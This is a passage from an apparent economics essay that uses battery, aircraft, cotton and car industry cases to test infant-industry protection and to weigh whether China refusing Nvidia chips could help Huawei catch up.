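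China opened the market in stages. In May 2018 two industry associations published a list that included LG and Samsung, but being listed did not qualify their batteries for subsidies. An expert who helped compile it told Yang and Sun that China could open up because "we are confident about our own products". The ministry abolished its own list on 21 June 2019, according to the notice in SMM's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology abolishes the Standard conditions* (2019). Foreign makers doubted this would change much while subsidies continued, but in early 2020 officials admitted a Shanghai-built Tesla with LG batteries to the subsidy scheme, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *China Includes Two Electric Vehicle Models Equipped with Korean Company Batteries*.

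### CATL and BYD after protection ended

CATL's founder, Zeng Yuqun, worried about losing government support. In a 2017 email to staff, he cited a Chinese saying that a pig can fly in a typhoon, and asked what would happen once the typhoon passed.

CATL and BYD had 18.2% of the world market in 2015 and about a third in the first ten months of 2018. In the first ten months of 2026 they had 54.0%, according to figures from the Korean firm SNE Research in 储能世界's *全球EV电池市场* (2026). CATL alone supplied 438.7 gigawatt-hours, enough for almost nine million cars with 50-kilowatt-hour batteries. The two companies therefore gained more market share after the list ended than while it was in force.

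These figures reflect foreign demand for Chinese batteries as well as a large home market. The seven Chinese companies in the world's top ten supplied about 840 GWh, while all the electric cars sold in China used 654 GWh. Even if these companies had supplied every battery in China, they would have sold at least 186 GWh elsewhere, or 38% of the market outside China. BYD puts most of its batteries in its own cars, so its 56 GWh abroad is weaker evidence of what other carmakers choose. Without BYD, the Chinese companies' share of the foreign market was at least 27%.

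The Chinese battery industry thus clearly passes the second test of lasting capability, survival without protection. It also passes the first, because its companies now lead in volume and are at least competitive in quality. Electrek's *CATL EV batteries significantly outperform rivals in degradation, MS tests shows* (2026) reports that in Morgan Stanley's tests, CATL's batteries lost less capacity with use than competitors' batteries.

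China also looks strong on the third test, production without foreign inputs, though no embargo has tested this. By 2018 it had half the world's capacity for smelting cobalt, an expensive ingredient in many batteries. Its companies have since moved largely to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no cobalt. LFP made up 57.3% of the world market in the first eight months of 2026 (황, 2026, *글로벌 EV 배터리 19.7% 성장⋯中 7개사 점유율 73.3%*).

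The list kept out foreign companies but left dozens of Chinese ones competing for the same carmakers, as they still do. 濮 (2026), in *动力电池10月考*, describes carmakers such as Xiaomi and Li Auto forming close partnerships with smaller battery suppliers, and DIGITIMES's *BYD's China EV battery market share slips as overseas installations surge 66.5%* (2026) reports that BYD's share of the Chinese market has fallen. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that China's electric-car industry needed both policy and competition to succeed.

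### What the list added to the subsidies

The growth of CATL and BYD doesn't by itself show what the list achieved, because China was also subsidizing electric-car purchases. Barwick, who also worked on the study of car joint ventures, and three other economists tried to separate the effects of the two policies. They used data on annual sales of electric models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, along with each model's battery supplier and subsidy.

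Battery makers don't publish what each battery costs them, so Barwick and colleagues worked backwards from the price of the car:

car price = battery cost + cost of the rest of the car + battery maker's margin + carmaker's margin

They estimated the carmaker's margin from how strongly buyers react to prices, the battery maker's margin from a model of bargaining between the two companies, and the cost of the rest of the car from features such as its power. They took the remainder as the cost of the battery.

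Barwick and colleagues then tested whether this cost fell as a supplier made more batteries. Because a supplier with low costs for other reasons also sells more, they used only the part of each supplier's growth that came from subsidies. A supplier whose customers happened to sell cars in a country with generous subsidies got more orders for reasons unrelated to its own performance. If its costs then fell faster than its rivals' costs, experience was the likely cause.

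The estimated learning rate is 7.5% in the January 2025 version of the study, after allowing for technical progress, larger factories and the price of materials. It was 8.6% in a draft described in EPIC's *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024), and is 9.2% in the current version by Barwick and colleagues. The standard error in the January version implies a range from about 1% to 14%, which is much wider than the differences between versions. All three estimates are well below the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. Battery makers also seem to have learned very little from one another. A rival's output contributed only 4.4% as much to a company's learning as the company's own output did, though that estimate is very imprecise.

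In 2014, by the study's estimates, leading Chinese suppliers' batteries cost about $750 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $650 for Korean suppliers and $550 for Japanese ones. The Chinese companies caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020. To find out how much the list contributed, Barwick and colleagues simulated the market with and without it, keeping the subsidies the same. In the January version, the list raised Chinese suppliers' sales between 2016 and 2020 by 24% and cut foreign suppliers' sales by 14%.

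| Group | Gain or loss from the list |
|---|---|
| Chinese battery suppliers | over $3.17 billion |
| Chinese car buyers | −$0.80 billion |
| Chinese carmakers | small gain, after losses in 2016 and 2017 |
| Europe, Japan, South Korea, the US and Canada | −$5.88 billion |

China as a whole gained roughly $2.4 billion, plus whatever its carmakers earned, while other countries lost more than twice as much. So the list meets Bastable's condition for China, unlike most of the earlier cases. But it helped China far less than the subsidies, which cost $22.3 billion and, according to the same model, left the country about $30 billion better off after that cost.

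If the list raised Chinese suppliers' cumulative output by 24%, a learning rate of 7.5% to 9.2% implies that it lowered their unit costs by only 2% to 3%. CATL and BYD probably gained more than the average, because the list concentrated sales among them. But even if it had doubled their output, their costs would have fallen by less than 10%, and in 2014 they were about 15% above Korean costs and 36% above Japanese ones. Most of the catching up must therefore have come from technical progress and from sales that Chinese suppliers would have made without the list in a fast-growing, subsidised market.

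This may understate the list's effect, because the study doesn't model companies' decisions about whether to enter the industry or where to build factories. If the list persuaded investors to finance plants that CATL would otherwise not have built, the simulation leaves out that benefit. It also leaves out whatever Chinese engineers and suppliers might have learned from LG's Nanjing factory if LG had kept it.

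The policy's effect also depended on its timing. Barwick and colleagues simulated a list that ran from 2021 to 2024. By then, foreign suppliers would have had a much longer lead in experience, and battery costs had already fallen below $200 per kilowatt-hour, so there was less to gain from learning. In the simulation, Chinese suppliers' extra profits were about a tenth as large, and China lost overall. Barwick and colleagues also conclude in the current version that the policy would have harmed China if it had come five years later.

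### Why AI chips are a harder case

Chinese battery makers were close to the leaders when protection began. They already supplied well over half of the electric models sold in China, and their batteries did the same job as Korean ones but cost somewhat more. At the 2014 cost gap, a Chinese battery of 42 kilowatt-hours, the average size in the study, cost about $4,200 more than a Korean one. Subsidies for fully electric cars averaged $4,700 across the 13 countries, and the most generous Chinese ones were much larger, so a subsidy could cover most or all of the difference for the buyer. Nvidia's best chip, by contrast, is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's.

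Battery makers could also respond to extra orders by building more factories. They could buy foreign machinery, and no foreign government was trying to stop them. The industry is still growing quickly. In the first ten months of 2026, China made 2,078 GWh of batteries for vehicles and power storage, 61% more than a year earlier. A subsidy or an approved list therefore led fairly quickly to more production, which gave battery makers more experience. Orders for Huawei's chips can't increase production and experience as quickly while memory and foundry capacity limit how many chips it can make.

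Chips, however, have a higher learning rate than batteries, which strengthens the case for protection. At the 20% rate for memory chips, 24% more cumulative output would cut unit costs by almost 7%, more than twice the saving for batteries. Refusing foreign chips could therefore bring larger gains than the battery list did, but only if Chinese makers can produce the additional chips.

It is hard to say whether AI chips in 2025 were more like batteries in 2016 or in 2021. The foreign leader in chips was far ahead, as in the case of the late battery list that harmed China. But AI chips were still improving quickly, so a company that learned to make them well had more to gain than a battery maker would have had in 2021.

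### The case for expecting a repeat

Those who expect chips to follow batteries can point out that batteries had also looked very difficult to make. The process has hundreds of settings to adjust, and tiny impurities ruin the product. Tesla and Panasonic initially scrapped 80% to 90% of the output at their Nevada factory, and took years to cut that to 15%. Chip factories face much the same problem.

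Chinese companies also lagged in ternary batteries, which use nickel and cobalt to store more energy for their weight. They mostly made LFP batteries, while Korean and Japanese companies led in ternary ones. In 2017 and 2018 China changed its subsidies to reward denser batteries and longer driving range. According to CSIS's *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, the resulting demand pushed CATL and BYD to develop ternary batteries. If LG and Samsung had been on the approved list, they would probably have won many of those orders. Instead Chinese suppliers got the money and had to solve the engineering problems, and by late 2018 CATL had won a contract with BMW, one of Samsung's main customers. Koo Hoe-jin, director of South Korea's battery industry association, likewise said the policy "gave Chinese rivals time to catch up with the technology".

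On this view, a forecast based on today's memory shortage is too pessimistic, because the orders Huawei can't yet fill will pay for the work that ends the shortage. The ternary episode does show that protected suppliers can master a technology they had neglected, and the simulations would largely miss such an effect. But the battery list diverted orders away from LG and Samsung, whereas US export controls already direct Huawei's memory and manufacturing orders to Chinese suppliers.

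## Aircraft in Brazil, China and Russia

Aircraft makers offer better evidence on the third test of lasting capability, which is whether an industry can keep producing without foreign inputs. No foreign government cut off Japan's memory makers, South Korea's carmakers or China's battery companies, so their success doesn't show whether they could have. An airliner needs engines and electronics that very few companies can make, and most of those companies are American or European. Brazil's Embraer bought such parts abroad and became a leading maker of regional jets. China's COMAC also buys them abroad, and the United States has restricted its supply twice since 2025. Russia lost access to Western parts in 2022 and has been trying to build jets without them since.

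### Embraer and the parts it didn't make

Brazil's government founded Embraer in 1969 to manufacture the Bandeirante, a 19-seat turboprop. *Learning, Technical Progress and Competitiveness in The Commuter Aircraft Industry* (Frischtak, 1992) traces the company's origins to the 1940s, when Brazil set up an aeronautical engineering school modelled on MIT. By 1988 the school had trained more than 3,000 engineers. A state research centre that employed the school's graduates designed the Bandeirante to replace the air force's ageing transport planes. Embraer started with the centre's team of 150 engineers and technicians, and an air force order for 80 aircraft.

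The team could design an aircraft but had never made one in quantity. Embraer learned to do that by building an Italian jet trainer under licence, with Italian and Brazilian engineers working side by side. The trainer's maker, Aermacchi, also agreed to provide ten years of help with improving the Bandeirante.

Import barriers mattered most for light aircraft. Brazil imported 2,485 of them between 1964 and 1974, mainly from the American companies Cessna (59%), Piper (24%) and Beechcraft (10%). Embraer told all three that the government would keep out every foreign producer except the one that agreed to work with Embraer. The government then raised its tariff from 7% to 50% and added other barriers. Cessna had the most sales to lose, but Piper accepted Embraer's terms in 1974. Embraer would pay no royalties, could change the designs, and would gradually raise the Brazilian share of the parts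 to 70–75%. Piper received a percentage on the components it shipped.

By late 1991 Embraer had built more than 2,300 Pipers, over half of all the aircraft it had made. But Frischtak found that Embraer learned much less about production from them than from the Italian jet, because the Pipers were simpler than aircraft it already made. The main benefit was probably gaining Piper's knowledge of marketing and servicing. Protection therefore brought Embraer a lot of work but not the skills that mattered most to its later success.

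The Bandeirante had to compete abroad without protection. Foreign airlines bought 44% of the 324 that Embraer built up to 1980, and from 1979 to 1982 the aircraft had almost a third of the American market for aircraft of its size. It used 27% to 36% more fuel than its main competitors. Airlines bought it anyway because it was sturdy and moderately priced, and because Brazil offered loans at 9% while customers of American manufacturers paid 15% to 18%. A US trade commission estimated that the cheap credit was worth 9% to 20% of the price. Operators also praised the aircraft's reliable, well-established engines, which Embraer had bought abroad.

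Embraer never tried to make engines or avionics (an aircraft's electronic systems), or to have other Brazilian companies make them. According to Frischtak, this was because they were very difficult to make and Embraer wanted to sell its aircraft widely. It also didn't replace smaller foreign parts one by one, since it needed many kinds in small numbers and making them locally would have been uneconomic. Brazil's computer makers, by contrast, had to buy overpriced parts from protected local suppliers.

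Embraer's troubles around 1990 came from its choice of products. It borrowed heavily to develop the CBA-123, a very advanced 19-seater that cost more than $5.5 million, or about $290,000 a seat. Airlines balked at anything above $200,000 a seat. Customers had paid for 156 options, but none became a firm order. Sales of Embraer's military trainer also fell, from 45 in 1987 to none in 1990 and 1991. The company made large losses in both years, and in 1992 the government decided to sell it.

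Frischtak doubted at the time that Embraer should develop a regional jet and thought it would be wiser to lengthen its existing 30-seat turboprop, but the jet went on to revive the company. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the government completed the privatisation in December 1994 and that the jet, the EMB-145, first flew the following August, almost four years later than planned. Embraer then developed a shorter version for another $100 million and, as Warwick later reported, expected to build 1,000 of the two types combined. Reuters' *Brazil hails zero US tariff on aircraft exports* (2026) lists aircraft as Brazil's third-largest export to the United States in both 2024 and 2025.

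Noahpinion's *How Brazil built a world-beating aircraft manufacturer* accordingly treats Embraer as an exemplary success of industrial policy. Frischtak's other objection, about cost, is harder to dismiss. Most makers of small airliners had cost their governments $1 billion to $2 billion. If a government instead invested $1 billion at 7%, the return of $70 million each year would train 350 scientists or engineers at $200,000 each. Embraer's exports show that the company became competitive, but not that Brazil gained more from it than it would have from training those scientists or engineers.

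Embraer clearly passes the first two tests of lasting capability and fails the third, because a foreign government could stop its production by withholding engines. It has some protection because American airlines need its jets. When the Trump administration announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, three American regional carriers warned the Commerce Department that the tariff would endanger regional air travel. Meier, in *The Uniqueness of the E175 Jet Helped Embraer Escape Trump's Super Tariff*, considers their lobbying decisive in winning an exemption. An engine embargo would hurt the same airlines, so Washington has a good reason not to impose one. Huawei has no American customers who would lobby for it in this way.

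### The C919's orders and its engine

COMAC, a Chinese state company, makes the C919, a single-aisle airliner for 158 to 192 passengers that competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It has flown passengers since May 2023. State airlines have been its assured buyers. COMAC had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, and Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) shows that 42 of them went to China Eastern, China Southern and Air China. Each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for an A320, so the airlines are using it regularly.

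COMAC's C919 has plenty of orders. On 7 December, the first day of China's main air show, COMAC announced deals for 210 more of the jets, all with Chinese buyers, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026). Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 aircraft secures over 200 orders at Airshow China* (2026) reports that leasing companies were the largest customers, with 150 between them.

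COMAC delivered about 16 aircraft in 2025, according to *Zhuhai Airshow Day 1* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy Tianlux. The three big state airlines had scheduled 33 deliveries for 2026, but COMAC had handed over only 13 by 3 December. At the 2025 rate, COMAC would take 13 years to build the aircraft ordered on that one day.

COMAC's most serious dependence is on the LEAP-1C engine from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, reports that the Trump administration suspended exports of the engine and related technology to China during the 2025 trade dispute, then restored the licences. This resembled the H20 episode of the same year, except that China had no engine of its own to turn to.

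The United States tightened supply again in autumn 2026. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reports that the Commerce Department began limiting how many parts it licenses for COMAC. According to *美国放缓飞机零部件对华出口* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, the purpose was to prevent stockpiling, and officials were also considering new controls on landing gear and hydraulic fluid. Chinese chip companies had stockpiled memory in 2024. Sources in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China* describe the parts as leverage for future concessions.

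C919 deliveries stopped for about two months, until late November, so the pause began roughly when the licences slowed. *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, by the aviation research firm CAPA, reports that deliveries fell by 35% and links the drop to restricted access to Western engines and avionics. But American restrictions in the autumn can't explain the whole shortfall, because an even schedule would have required about 25 deliveries by the end of September and COMAC had made at most 13. CAPA also notes that COMAC's aircraft programmes are still maturing and that its factories have never reached the planned scale.

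More protection would not have helped COMAC. China still buys foreign airliners, and on the day COMAC received its big orders, China Southern chose CFM engines for 63 new Airbus jets. Refusing those jets would have left COMAC with a longer waiting list and China Southern with fewer aircraft. Huawei is in much the same position while it lacks memory chips.

The CJ-1000A, a Chinese engine, is fairly close to approval. 于 cites a South China Morning Post report that it has completed most of its tests and could be certified in 2027 or 2028. Its developers want it to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C. Once the engine is certified, COMAC must fit it to a C919, fly the aircraft and have it approved again, because a new engine changes the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and how the engine works with the flight controls. Regulators must also inspect production quality. Wang Jian,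 a former chief engineer at a China Southern base, said the aim was to secure supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace every imported engine.

Europe's regulator has also been testing the C919 with its existing engine. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reported in July that the flight tests were nearly finished but the approval date was still unclear. A version with the Chinese engine would need its own review before European airlines could use it. CAPA says domestic systems would give China more control but might make foreign airlines less confident about maintenance and spare parts.

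China may have delayed Airbus deliveries to press Europe to approve COMAC's C919. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that the deliveries were late because European approval was slow. If the claim is true, China was seeking access to a foreign market and did not expect that COMAC could fill the gap at home.

### Russia after the parts stopped

Russia's case began when the United States and the European Union banned sales of aircraft and parts to the country after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia had designed its two newest airliners, the regional Superjet and the larger MC-21, with many Western systems. After the ban, it decided to replace those systems with Russian ones and have both aircraft certified again.

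The loss of imports gave Russian manufacturers nearly complete protection, since airlines could no longer order new Airbus or Boeing jets. More than four and a half years later, neither all-Russian jet has its certificate, so manufacturers can't begin regular deliveries to airlines. Meanwhile, airlines will be able to keep their existing Superjets for longer, according to ch-aviation's *Russian regulator extends SSJ 100 service life to 20 years*.

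Dmitry Yadrov, head of the aviation regulator Rosaviatsiya, told state television in June 2026 that Russia had needed to replace the MC-21's components completely. Миронов, in *Новый пассажирский самолет МС-21 прошел около 45% летной программы сертификации*, quotes him calling their approval perhaps one of the most important tasks, with some certified and others still to come.

Russia has made real progress on the hardest part, the engine. In June 2026 the regulator certified the PD-8, a Russian engine for the Superjet. Ferra.ru's *Российский двигатель ПД-8 для SJ-100 официально признали годным к полётам* (2026) describes it as Russian from its materials to its assembly, and reports that it took about six years to develop instead of the usual twelve. The engines had run for more than 6,500 hours, and engineers had tested how they handled ice, hail, birds, water and a blade breaking off.

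Russia started work on the PD-8 in 2020, while it could still buy a foreign engine. China is developing the CJ-1000A while it imports the LEAP. Both countries used state money to prepare a substitute without first refusing the foreign product. A government that fears a cut-off has good reason to start early, but it doesn't have to deprive its airlines of foreign engines in the meantime.

The Superjet still needed other certifications after its engine was approved. Ten of its components received approval together in October (AEX.RU, *Росавиация выдала 10 свидетельств о годности комплектующих изделий для «Суперджет-100»*, 2026), and its avionics followed in early December (AEX.RU, *Ростех сертифицировал авионику для импортозамещенного SJ-100*, 2026). In June, a minister had promised that the whole aircraft would be certified within the year (Захарова, *Отечественный двигатель ПД-8 получил сертификат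 типа*). By September, certification was planned for early 2027 (Erin, *Полностью отечественный Superjet хотят сертифицировать в начале 2027 года*, 2026).

The MC-21's certification has slipped further. Герцен's *Росавиация назвала сроки сертификации МС-21, SJ-100 и Ил-114-300* (2026) suggests that in March the regulator still expected to certify the aircraft in 2026. By June the date was the end of 2027, according to Ведомости's *Летные испытания МС-21 планируют завершить в I квартале 2027 года* (2026). Yadrov gave an earlier date, mid-2027, in РИА Новости's *Росавиация назвала сроки сертификации самолета МС-21* (2026).

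The pace of certification flights supports the later date. The MC-21 had completed about 45% of them by early June and slightly over 60% by 11 November, according to Коммерсантъ's *Самолет МС-21 выполнил более 60% полетов по программе сертификации* (2026). At that rate, about three percentage points a month, the remaining flights would take until around the end of 2027. More test aircraft could speed this up, and Ryan's *First Production Russian Yakovlev MC-21-310 Flies* (2026) reported in August that the first production aircraft had flown.

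Production will be slow at first even with a certificate. Russia plans to make around 30 PD-8 engines a year, enough for 15 twin-engine Superjets if it keeps no spares.

### What a heavier part costs

A domestic substitute can work reliably and still make an aircraft worse. An airliner has a maximum take-off weight, so if its new parts are heavier and it carries the same passengers, it must carry less fuel. Its range is roughly

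range = k × ln(weight at take-off / weight at landing)

where k is larger for an aircraft with better aerodynamics and more efficient engines. Suppose a jet takes off at 80 tonnes with 18 tonnes of fuel, and burns all of it. If domestic parts add 3 tonnes, it can carry only 15 tonnes of fuel. The parts add less than 4% to the take-off weight, but the range falls by about 19%. If the domestic engine also burns 5% more fuel for the same thrust, the total loss is 22%. These numbers are invented and ignore reserve fuel, but they show why a country might pass the third test with an aircraft that few foreign airlines would want.

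A weaker AI chip is usually easier to compensate for than an inferior jet. An airline can't extend a jet's range by buying another one, but a company can make up for the lower speed of Ascend chips by connecting more of them, although this uses more electricity and requires more complicated software.

### Assembling a product and making its hardest parts

COMAC and Embraer can design an airframe, make hundreds of systems work together and prove to regulators that the result is safe, which companies in most countries can't do. Frischtak found that Embraer's learning curve for its 30-seat Brasilia was as good as those of the world's leading manufacturers. But a company doesn't learn from this work how to make a turbine blade that survives inside a jet engine. The engine maker has to learn that separately, with different materials, machines and engineers.

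Orders for finished aircraft pay for engine development only if someone directs the money there. As long as COMAC can buy the LEAP, each C919 it sells gives engine experience to CFM rather than to the CJ-1000A's developers. Likewise, refusing Nvidia's chips could increase orders for Huawei's 910C without giving any Chinese memory maker practice, because the 910C uses foreign dies and memory.

Replacing many parts at once creates a further problem, because the aircraft has to wait for the last of them:

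time to certificate = longest time for any one part + time to test the whole aircraft

If a jet needs 40 new systems and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready on schedule, the chance that all 40 are ready is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A programme can miss its date even when nearly every supplier delivers on time. This may partly explain why Russian officials have had to revise their promises so often.

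Safety certification lengthens both parts of that calculation. An engine maker has to run destructive tests and document them, and a later change of supplier can require new evidence. AI chips need no such certification, so Huawei can sell a chip with a new kind of memory without a regulator's approval. Customers do their own testing, but a faulty chip usually delays a training run rather than endangering lives, and they can start with a few thousand chips and replace the bad ones. Once a Chinese company can make good high-bandwidth memory in quantity, Huawei should be able to adopt it much faster than COMAC can adopt the CJ-1000A.

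Delays set chipmakers back further than engine makers, however. An airliner can sell for decades, and the CJ-1000A's developers would be satisfied with beating the LEAP by 7%, so an engine that arrives five years late may still be worth buying. If Nvidia's best chips keep improving at their recent rate, a chip that only matched today's best would be about 11 times slower than the leader if it arrived five years late.

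## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hyundai, Embraer, CATL, Huawei's exchange business and Japan's memory makers all caught up with foreign leaders and kept selling when they had to compete. Brazil's computer makers and Malaysia's Proton mostly didn't. The table shows how the main cases began and how they did on the three tests of lasting capability.

| Case | Barrier to foreign products | Gap at the start | Foreign equipment and parts | Domestic rivals | Exports | Gap narrowed? | Survived opening? | Could produce if cut off? |
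|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small computers, Brazil | Ban, 1977–1992 | Prices 87% above US in 1984 | Restricted | Many, mostly small | Few | For a few years | A few makers | No |
| Memory chips, Japan | Quotas to mid-1970s, then informal pressure | US makers well ahead | Open, with licences | About ten | Almost a third of 16K output | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Exchanges, China | Official preference from 1996 | No digital exchanges in 1982 | Open | Four main makers | 60% of Huawei's sales by 2005 | Yes | Yes | Only from stockpiled chips |
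| Cars, South Korea | Ban, 1962 to late 1980s (Japanese cars to 1999) | Kit assembly only | Open | Several | 38% of output in 1993 | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Cars, Malaysia | High tariffs, 1980s to 2008 | Kit assembly only | Open | One, later two | Under 10% of sales | Little | No | Untested |
| Car batteries, China | No subsidy for cars with foreign batteries, 2015–2019 | Costs 15–36% above leaders' | Open | Dozens | At least 38% of market outside China in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
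| Aircraft, Brazil | Barriers to light aircraft from about 1974 | First airliner burned 27–36% more fuel | Open | None | 44% of early airliners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Airliners, China | None | Foreign engines and electronics | Restricted twice since 2025 | None | Hardly any | Too early | Too early | No |
| Airliners, Russia | Foreign sanctions since 2022 | Many foreign systems | Cut off | None of similar size | None | No | Still closed | Not yet |

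The strictness of the barrier explains little about how well domestic industries did. Chinese telephone operators kept buying foreign exchanges throughout, and their domestic suppliers did as well as any industry in the table. Brazil banned foreign small computers and most of its own makers disappeared, but South Korea's ban on foreign cars lasted longer and Hyundai flourished. None of these industries has kept up normal production through a lasting cut-off.

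### Allowing for the choice of cases

Hyundai and CATL are well known because they succeeded, and Brazil's computer industry because it failed visibly. Many protected industries did neither, and few people have written about them. This can make protection look much more successful than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that governments protect 100 industries and ten become competitive. If researchers study eight of those ten and only four of the other 90, two-thirds of the published cases are successes.

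Any list of conditions for success could fit the cases by chance. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so with only nine cases, some combination will probably fit by luck. Studies that compare many regions or industries within one country are a useful check because they include regions and industries that were unremarkable.

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), on French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars, is the most convincing of these studies. The blockade kept British goods out along the French coast, but they still got in through southern Europe (Juhász 2015, an earlier draft). British yarn therefore had to take a much longer route to northern France, while its route to the south changed far less. If a kilometre by sea counts as 0.15 kilometres by land, the average region's distance from London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres.

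Juhász tested whether spinning capacity grew more between 1803 and 1812 in regions where this distance had risen more. A region at the 75th percentile of the rise gained more capacity than one at the 25th, by about as much as the average region's entire capacity in 1812. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern, so the loss of British competition probably caused the growth. Total French capacity rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, so the north wasn't just taking work from the south.

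The effect lasted long after the war. Each extra spindle that a region gained from protection by 1812 led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The protected regions also had higher industrial income per person until the second half of the century.

*The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a critique by an economic-history blogger, points out, however, that France continued to ban British textiles after the blockade ended, until 1860. In the late 1850s, French spinners produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones. French machine-spun yarn had cost at least twice as much as British yarn at the start of the blockade, and in the late 1850s French cotton goods still cost about 25% more than British ones, although French wages were over a third lower. The price gap thus seems to have narrowed a great deal in half a century without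 closing.

An accident of war is also limited evidence about policy. Sceptics object that such experiments leave out the practical difficulties, including a government's limited information and the influence of lobbyists, according to a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Napoleon disliked cotton's dependence on imported raw material and offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax instead, so he hadn't chosen cotton as a promising industry.

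Turkey is a better place to look for ordinary government decisions. In the 1960s and 1970s, any firm that began making a product Turkey had been importing could ask the government to ban the imports, and officials generally agreed. Krueger and Tuncer (1980), in *Microeconomic Aspects of Productivity Growth Under Import Substitution*, studied 18 private industries from 1963 to 1976, along with 91 individual firms. They calculated

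productivity growth = output growth − weighted average growth of labour, capital and materials

where each input's weight is its share in the value of output. If protected companies were learning quickly, they should have got noticeably more out of the same inputs each year. Turkish manufacturing output grew by 13.5% a year, but productivity grew by only 1.84%, compared with 2.1% in the United States and 3.66% in Japan. Some of the industries that Turkey most wanted to develop did worse. Productivity grew by 0.46% a year in chemicals and 0.62% in non-electrical machinery, and it fell by 0.93% in basic metals.

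Krueger and Tuncer concluded that the infant-industry argument did not hold in Turkey, but they did not test statistically whether more protected industries had done better. Harrison (1994) ran that test on their data in *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument* and found that productivity had grown faster in the more protected industries. The relationship was statistically significant on two of three industry-wide measures.

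With so few industries, one or two can decide the result. Rubber and petroleum were both highly protected, but productivity grew rapidly in rubber and fell by 8.8% a year in petroleum. Officials may also have protected the industries with the best prospects. The Turkish data therefore don't settle the matter, though they show that a country can protect almost everything for years without rapid gains in productivity. Harrison remained sceptical of protection in general. In *Trade, Foreign Investment, and Industrial Policy for Developing Countries*, Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare (2009) reviewed the wider evidence and found little sign that countries benefit from policies that distort prices to promote an industry.

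Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, found much larger gains in South Korea. Between 1973 and 1979 the government promoted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It started because it feared that American troops would leave, and the drive ended after President Park Chung-hee's assassination, so neither date depended on how well the industries were doing. Lane estimated

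effect = growth of targeted industries since 1972 − growth of other manufacturing since 1972

Relative to other industries, the output of South Korea's targeted industries more than doubled and their labour productivity rose by over 15%. They kept their advantage after the drive ended. Lenders had not expected this, and in 1969 the World Bank had concluded that the country had no comparative advantage in making steel.

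This was mainly a subsidy programme, however. Subsidised loans for government priorities made up half of all domestic credit, at interest rates averaging five percentage points below the usual ones. Companies in the targeted industries could import inputs with little or no duty, and Lane found that these industries had less protection from competing imports than others did. The study is good evidence for cheap credit and easy access to foreign inputs, but no evidence for shutting out rivals' products. Juhász, by contrast, studied the exclusion of imports, as did Krueger and Tuncer, although Turkish firms also received some subsidised credit.

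Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, report that recent studies are more favourable to industrial policy than older ones, which relied largely on correlations. Juhász wrote the French study and Lane the Korean one, so their view isn't independent of that evidence. Industrial policy also includes loans and subsidies, so a government could accept their conclusion without refusing any Nvidia chips.

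### Which conditions hold up

Every industry in the table that caught up could buy foreign machinery and parts while it was learning. Brazil's computer makers and Russia's aircraft makers couldn't buy them freely, and both did badly. Turkey fits this pattern too. Krueger and Tuncer found that productivity there grew quickly in the early 1960s, when importing was fairly easy, and more slowly later in the decade, when firms struggled to get permits for materials and spare parts.

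French cotton is the exception, because Britain banned exports of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. France was refusing the product while Britain denied it the equipment, much as with China and AI chips today. But an early spinning machine cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, French mechanics could build one, and a mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. An industry therefore needs equipment it can buy or copy, but this isn't enough, since Proton could buy foreign machinery and still failed.

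Proton's weakness was that it depended on Mitsubishi's designs. Hyundai, Embraer, Huawei and CATL could develop their own products, which let them respond when technology or customers changed. Brazil's telephone exchange, Trópico, is a partial exception. Its designers were Brazilian, but its home market was too small, and a company needs enough sales, at home or abroad, to pay for its next product.

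Competition helps when unhappy customers can find a better product, whether domestic or foreign, so the number of domestic rivals is a poor guide to an industry's success. Brazil had many computer makers, but customers in its legal market had to choose among small firms making similar copies. Embraer had no serious domestic competitor, yet it sold many of its aircraft to foreign airlines that could easily have bought from someone else.

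Exports provide that kind of competition, but they are also a result of success, so the table makes them look more important than they are. Chinese exchange makers had won about a fifth of their home market before they exported much, and Chinese battery makers also did much of their early learning at home. Both had enormous domestic markets, which Malaysia and Brazil lacked. Exporting also doesn't guarantee that an industry will catch up. Cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828, but French spinners were still well behind Britain's 30 years later.

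The speed of the leaders determines how long catching up takes. If the leader's product is G times as good and doubles in performance every L years, while the follower's doubles every F years, catching up takes

t = log₂G / (1/F − 1/L) years

A company that starts with a quarter of the leader's performance and doubles it every two years needs eight years to catch up if the leader doubles every four years, and 20 if the leader doubles every two and a half. Japan's memory makers are the exception, because they overtook the Americans in one of the fastest-moving industries in the world. Experience with one generation of memory chip was of little use in making most later ones, which helped the Japanese because the leaders also had to start learning again.

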